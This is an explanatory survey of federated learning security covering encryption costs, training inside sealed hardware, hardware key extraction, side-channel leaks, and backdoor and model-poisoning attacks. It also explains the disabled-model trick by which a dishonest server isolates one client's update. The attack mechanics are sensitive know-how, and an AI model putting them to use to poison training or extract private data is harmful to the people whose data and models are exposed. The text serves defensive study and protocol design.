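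| Dataset | Clients | Training time | Encrypted | Pooled, unencrypted | One client alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer records | 10 | 91 seconds | 96.9% | 97.8% | 93.9% |
| MNIST | 10 | 88 minutes | 89.9% | 92.1% | 87.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 50 | 61 hours | 67.8% | 68.4% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 175 hours | 51.8% | 54.6% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 1,404 hours | 41.1% | 43.6% | 8.2% |

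Encryption costs little accuracy but a great deal of time. The last row comes to almost two months for a small network that is wrong more often than right. (The times for 50 clients are extrapolations from single iterations, and the two CIFAR accuracies come from a simulation without encryption.)

More recent systems are faster. *HADES* (Kaynak, Bayramoglu and Sav, 2026) encrypts only the part of the model that handles the most sensitive features, and trains a second, unencrypted network on the rest. In tests, this cut training time by about 7% to 28%, depending on the network. Using the freed space in each ciphertext for more training examples saved more time. On MNIST, going from 256 encrypted features and one image at a time to 64 features and four images reduced the run from 15,338 seconds to 3,603. But clients can read the unencrypted network, which has equal weight in the combined answer,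 so a state-adaptive attacker could still watch and poison that half.

Encrypted training runs much faster on graphics processors. In *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, Mihara (2026) ran 100 encrypted training steps in 293 seconds, while the same software took 14,268 seconds on an ordinary processor. Ten passes over 4,800 MNIST images took 49 minutes and reached 90.35% accuracy, compared with 90.41% without encryption. That is about 16 images a second, close to the 19 that POSEIDON's ten clients processed together with a different network. Mihara's test did not involve a federation of clients. Without encryption, an ordinary computer trains a network of this kind in seconds.

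### What encryption leaves to the attacker

Unlike sealed hardware, encryption only hides the model from clients. Anyone can encrypt any numbers with the public key, so a client can still send whatever update it likes. POSEIDON's guarantees cover clients that follow the protocol while trying to extract information from what they see, but not clients that send false updates.

Encryption also makes it harder for the server to defend itself. Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026), in *HE-OFT*, note that a server working on ciphertexts cannot inspect or compare values, so it cannot use an aggregation rule that depends on the data. This limit is more practical than absolute, since their own system picks the highest of several encrypted scores, though this takes minutes. Running Krum or a median over millions of encrypted parameters every round would take far more computation. That leaves the server with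 the weighted sum, which an attacker can ruin by sending huge random numbers without ever seeing the model. To prevent this, each client would have to prove that its update had a small norm, as under secure aggregation.

The operator can no longer see the model either. According to Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*, this makes it hard to tell whether training is working, when to stop it, and whether a client with poor data is harming it. Their method keeps the training encrypted and decrypts only an occasional copy of the model with noise added. Training continues from the version without noise, so the noise does not build up. On FEMNIST this gave a final error (loss) of 1.09, against 2.37 for a method that added noise to every client's update. The estimated privacy parameter $\varepsilon$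 was also lower, at 4.32 against 7.26, though a better attack than the ones they simulated could raise both estimates. The noisy copies are public, so each time the operator inspects the model, a malicious client can see it too. Yıldırım and colleagues found that less frequent inspections gave more privacy.

### Clients as data providers again

*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) proposed moving training off the phone altogether. Phones could train models of only about 10 to 20 million parameters. Coordinating large numbers of unreliable devices made the system hard to run and debug, and users couldn't check what the server did with their updates. The design also hides the model from clients, but only as a by-product, since none of these problems involves clients watching the model.

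In the new arrangement, a phone fetches an encryption key from a key service that runs in sealed hardware. The phone checks a public log for the service's software and for an access policy, which contains the exact program that may process the data. It then encrypts its training examples, uploads them once and takes no further part. The key service releases the decryption key only to sealed machines that can prove they are running the approved program. These machines run all the rounds of training among themselves, and the program adds noise for differential privacy before any result leaves them.

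Google first used such a system for statistics, which Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, described. By September 2026 it was also training language models for the Gboard keyboard, as Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report. They compared it with the older system, in which phones did the training:

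| | Training on phones | Training in sealed servers |
|---|---|---|
| Phones that contributed to a Japanese model | 8.5 million in 38 days | 17.8 million in about 6 days |
| Time to train an English model | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| Privacy budget of the English model (lower is better) | 0.641 | 0.215 |

In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed as fast with the new English model as with the old one. The hoped-for increase in model size has not happened yet. The largest models trained this way have 10 million parameters, and larger ones may need sealed graphics processors.

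According to the same paper, a phone in the old system could take part at most once every six days. By round 5,000 of an English model's training, no phone could have joined more than eight rounds, and at least 561 rounds separated a phone's turns. An attacker with a single phone would therefore have seen at most eight intermediate models by then. In the new system, the servers use each phone's data in up to three of 5,000 rounds, and the phone receives none of the intermediate models.

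Without access to the model, a malicious phone owner can only supply false data, and must commit to it before training starts. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that this does little damage when 0.1% of clients do it, which would mean about 17,800 uploads for the Japanese model. Like any data provider, the attacker also gets no further feedback until Google releases a new keyboard model.

The arrangement could also end the conflict between secure aggregation and robust aggregation. The program inside the sealed machines can read each upload separately, but no person can, so the program could compare the clients' updates or drop suspicious ones without exposing anyone's data. But the access policy makes the program public, so any attacker could become defence-aware by reading it. Google's design lets the operator load parameters at run time that don't appear in the public log, so a server could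 still keep its thresholds secret.

In exchange, the training data now leave the phone, which the original method was designed to prevent. Google's researchers have therefore redefined federated learning. The data no longer have to stay on the device, but clients must control which programs may use them, and that control depends on the hardware.

### How far the hardware can be trusted

In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two technologies that Google's training system runs on. The attackers place a device between the processor and its memory and record the traffic. SecurityWeek notes that this requires physical access to the machine. According to SC Media, the parts are cheap and neither Intel nor AMD intends to fix the weakness.

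Physical access matters much more when the sealed hardware belongs to the client. Phone owners have no physical access to Google's data centres, so insiders are the main danger from TEE.fail when the sealed hardware is on the server side. But a hospital that is supposed to train inside sealed hardware has the machine in its own building. The stolen keys include those that sign attestations, so the hospital could claim to be running the approved program while running any other. It could once again see the model and send any update, and the server would have less reason to suspect it than before.

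Insiders and fake clients can also work together. Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, looked for such weaknesses in Google's own platform, using programs that count records by group. Suppose an insider wants to know whether a particular person uses an iPhone. The insider submits fake records that all belong to Android groups and watches the encrypted message that one sealed machine sends to another. The message is 190 bytes long if the person's record belongs to one of the existing groups and 217 bytes if it opens a new one, so the insider can infer the answer without decrypting anything. A similar trick uses the amount of memory that the machine requests.

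Bell-Clark and colleagues now add padding of random length to the messages, and they propose randomizing memory requests too. They list four other leaks, including message timing, as open problems. They did not study model training, so their results do not show how much a similar attack would reveal there.

### One round, shared predictions or a piece of the model

Some methods reduce what a client sees without hiding everything. If clients contribute only once, no intermediate model exists for them to watch. Kanpak and colleagues combine this with encryption. Every client starts from the same public language or image model and trains two additions to it, an adapter that it keeps and a final layer that turns the model's features into scores for each class. The client uploads the encrypted change $\Delta_j$ to this final layer, along with encrypted counts $g_j$ of its examples in each class.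 The server computes the shared layer as

$$\theta^* = \theta_0 + \frac{\sum_j \operatorname{diag}(g_j)\,\Delta_j}{\sum_j g_j}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the common starting point. A client that has seen many examples of a class thus has more say in how the model recognises it, and a client that has seen none has no say.

The trained model is never decrypted, so a client uses it by sending encrypted features and gets back only a label. Across five tasks, accuracy was 61% to 79%, compared with 20% to 48% for a client training alone. This was 85% to 96% of the accuracy the same clients could have reached by releasing the model openly. One query took 443 to 1,713 seconds on a single processor core, or 56 to 255 seconds with a graphics processor, which is too slow for most uses.

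Because the counts are encrypted, a malicious client can exaggerate its own without the server seeing. If two honest clients each have 100 examples of some class and a third claims 800, the third determines 80% of how the model recognises that class. Kanpak and colleagues prove a protection against malicious clients, but it concerns the privacy of the inputs.

Limiting training to one round also lets backdoors persist, with or without encryption, because there is no later honest training to remove them. For model replacement, the attacker needs to see the model only once, and here the starting model is public. The attack would, however, be less precise than it is late in ordinary training.

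Clients can also exchange predictions instead of parameters. *Beyond Weights and Gradients* (Vargas Guerrero, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 202 publications and found a shift since 2021 towards such alternatives. In one common form, each client runs its own model on the same examples and sends the resulting probabilities, and the server trains a model to match them. This limits what an attacker can send, because a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose four honest clients give an image a probability of 0.9 of being a 7. An attacker who gives it 0 lowers the average to 0.72 and cannot lower it further. If clients send parameters, a single client can move a plain average by any amount. The limit also disappears if clients send raw scores, which have no upper bound. And if the server sends the combined predictions back each round, an attacker can still watch them change.

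In other systems, each participant holds only part of the model. In split learning, for example, the client computes the first layers and sends the intermediate results to the server, which computes the rest. The client never sees the later layers, but Vargas Guerrero and colleagues warn that the intermediate results can reveal the client's inputs.

The company Pluralis has developed a version for large models that strangers train together, described in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026). Each participant processes one piece of the model, and the system keeps transforming the pieces so that those from different times do not fit together. An attacker therefore cannot collect the whole model by occupying one position after another. For example, if a model has two weights in a row, and the first participant holds 2 and the second holds 3, an input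 of 1 comes out as 6. The system can multiply the first weight by 5 and divide the second by 5, which gives 10 and 0.6, and the output is still 6. Someone who copied the 2 before the change and the 0.6 after it would have a model that outputs 1.2.

The transformations added only 1.6% to the training time. They are meant to stop participants from taking the model away, so that a community can charge for its use. They do little against sabotage by participants, because each one still computes with its own piece of the model and could pass on false results.

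### The finished model

Hiding the intermediate models makes less difference if the clients receive the final one. They can test it for a backdoor, search for inputs that it gets wrong, and compare it with the next release. Cebere and colleagues' results suggest that, when a client takes part in every round, the final model can reveal as much about that client's data as the whole series of models.

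Keeping the final model on a server that only answers queries is not a complete solution either, because an attacker can often reconstruct a hidden model from its answers, as Avent and colleagues note. In Kanpak and colleagues' system, the shared layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of $d$ features plus a constant. If a client could see the scores, each query would give it one linear equation for every class, and only $d+1$ well-chosen queries would determine all the weights. RoBERTa-base, one of the models they used, has 768 features, so 769 queries would be enough. This is why their system returns only the label and limits how many queries each client may make.

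### What clients can do with a model they can read

A hospital that receives the global model can train it further on its own patients' data, run it without a network connection, and investigate the cases the model gets wrong. Under Kanpak and colleagues' system, the hospital can adapt only the part of the model it keeps, and every answer takes at least about a minute and requires other clients to cooperate.

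Clients that can read the model can also help to protect it. In *BaFFLe*, a group of clients test each new global model on their own data. Each client compares the model's errors in each class with those of recently accepted models, and objects if the errors in any class shift abruptly. If enough clients object, the server discards the update. In tests on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, this method caught all the backdoor attempts and rejected fewer than 5% of the clean models. It also works under secure aggregation, because the clients examine only the combined result.

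Some of the testers may be malicious. Suppose $n$ clients test the model, $f$ of them are malicious, and the server discards the update if at least $q$ object. The malicious testers can block good updates on their own if $f \ge q$. They can save a bad update by staying silent if fewer than $q$ honest testers remain. The server therefore needs

$$f < q \le n - f$$

If three of ten testers are malicious, any $q$ from 4 to 7 works, provided that all the honest testers notice the problem. With $q = 4$, it still works if up to three honest testers miss the problem, but with $q = 7$ all seven must notice it. They may all miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

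Clients don't strictly need to see the model for such tests. Sealed hardware on each client could run the test and report only the outcome, and Google's servers could set some uploads aside for testing. But clients would then depend on tests chosen by someone else, so a hospital that suspected a problem with one group of patients could not investigate it on its own.

### A server that sends different models

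Clients that can compare the models they received can also catch a dishonest server that sends them different ones. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2022), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that secure aggregation does not ensure that every client starts from the same model. A server that wants one client's update can send that client the real model and send everyone else a version that produces updates of zero.

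The server can easily make such a version of a network built from the common unit that computes $\max(0,\, ux + b)$ from an input $x$. If the server sets $b$ to −1,000, the maximum is 0 for any realistic input. Small changes to $u$ or $b$ then don't change the output, so their gradients are zero and training doesn't change them. If the server does this to a whole layer, nearly all of the network stops learning.

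In the example with three hospitals, the weighted updates of A, B and C were 0.06, −0.06 and 0.18. Under secure aggregation, an honest server learns only their sum, 0.18. If a dishonest server sends B and C the disabled model, they contribute zero and the sum is 0.06, A's contribution alone. Since A holds a tenth of the records, the server divides by 0.1 and recovers A's exact update, 0.6. The server does this while the cryptography works as designed. Adding more clients does not protect A, because the server can disable their models too.

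A hospital that inspected the disabled model would notice that it gives the same answer for every patient. Phones do not inspect the models they receive, so Pasquini and colleagues proposed building a check into the protocol. The random numbers that hide the updates cancel only if both clients in a pair generate the same ones. Under the proposal, each client generates them from the pair's shared secret and a fingerprint of the model it received. If the two clients received different models, the random numbers do not cancel and the server gets noise.

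This check needs only a fingerprint of the model, so it can be made to work while the model stays hidden from clients. If the clients use sealed hardware, the server encrypts the model separately for each machine, and the encrypted copies differ even when the model is the same. The sealed program would therefore have to compute the fingerprint after decryption. If clients instead compute on a model encrypted with the server's own key, they can compare the ciphertexts they received, but they could not tell from them whether the model had been disabled.

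In Google's new system, the server does not send the model to the phones, so it cannot send different models to different phones. Clients and outside auditors instead check the program in the public log. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) also combines sealed hardware at the server with auditing by the clients.
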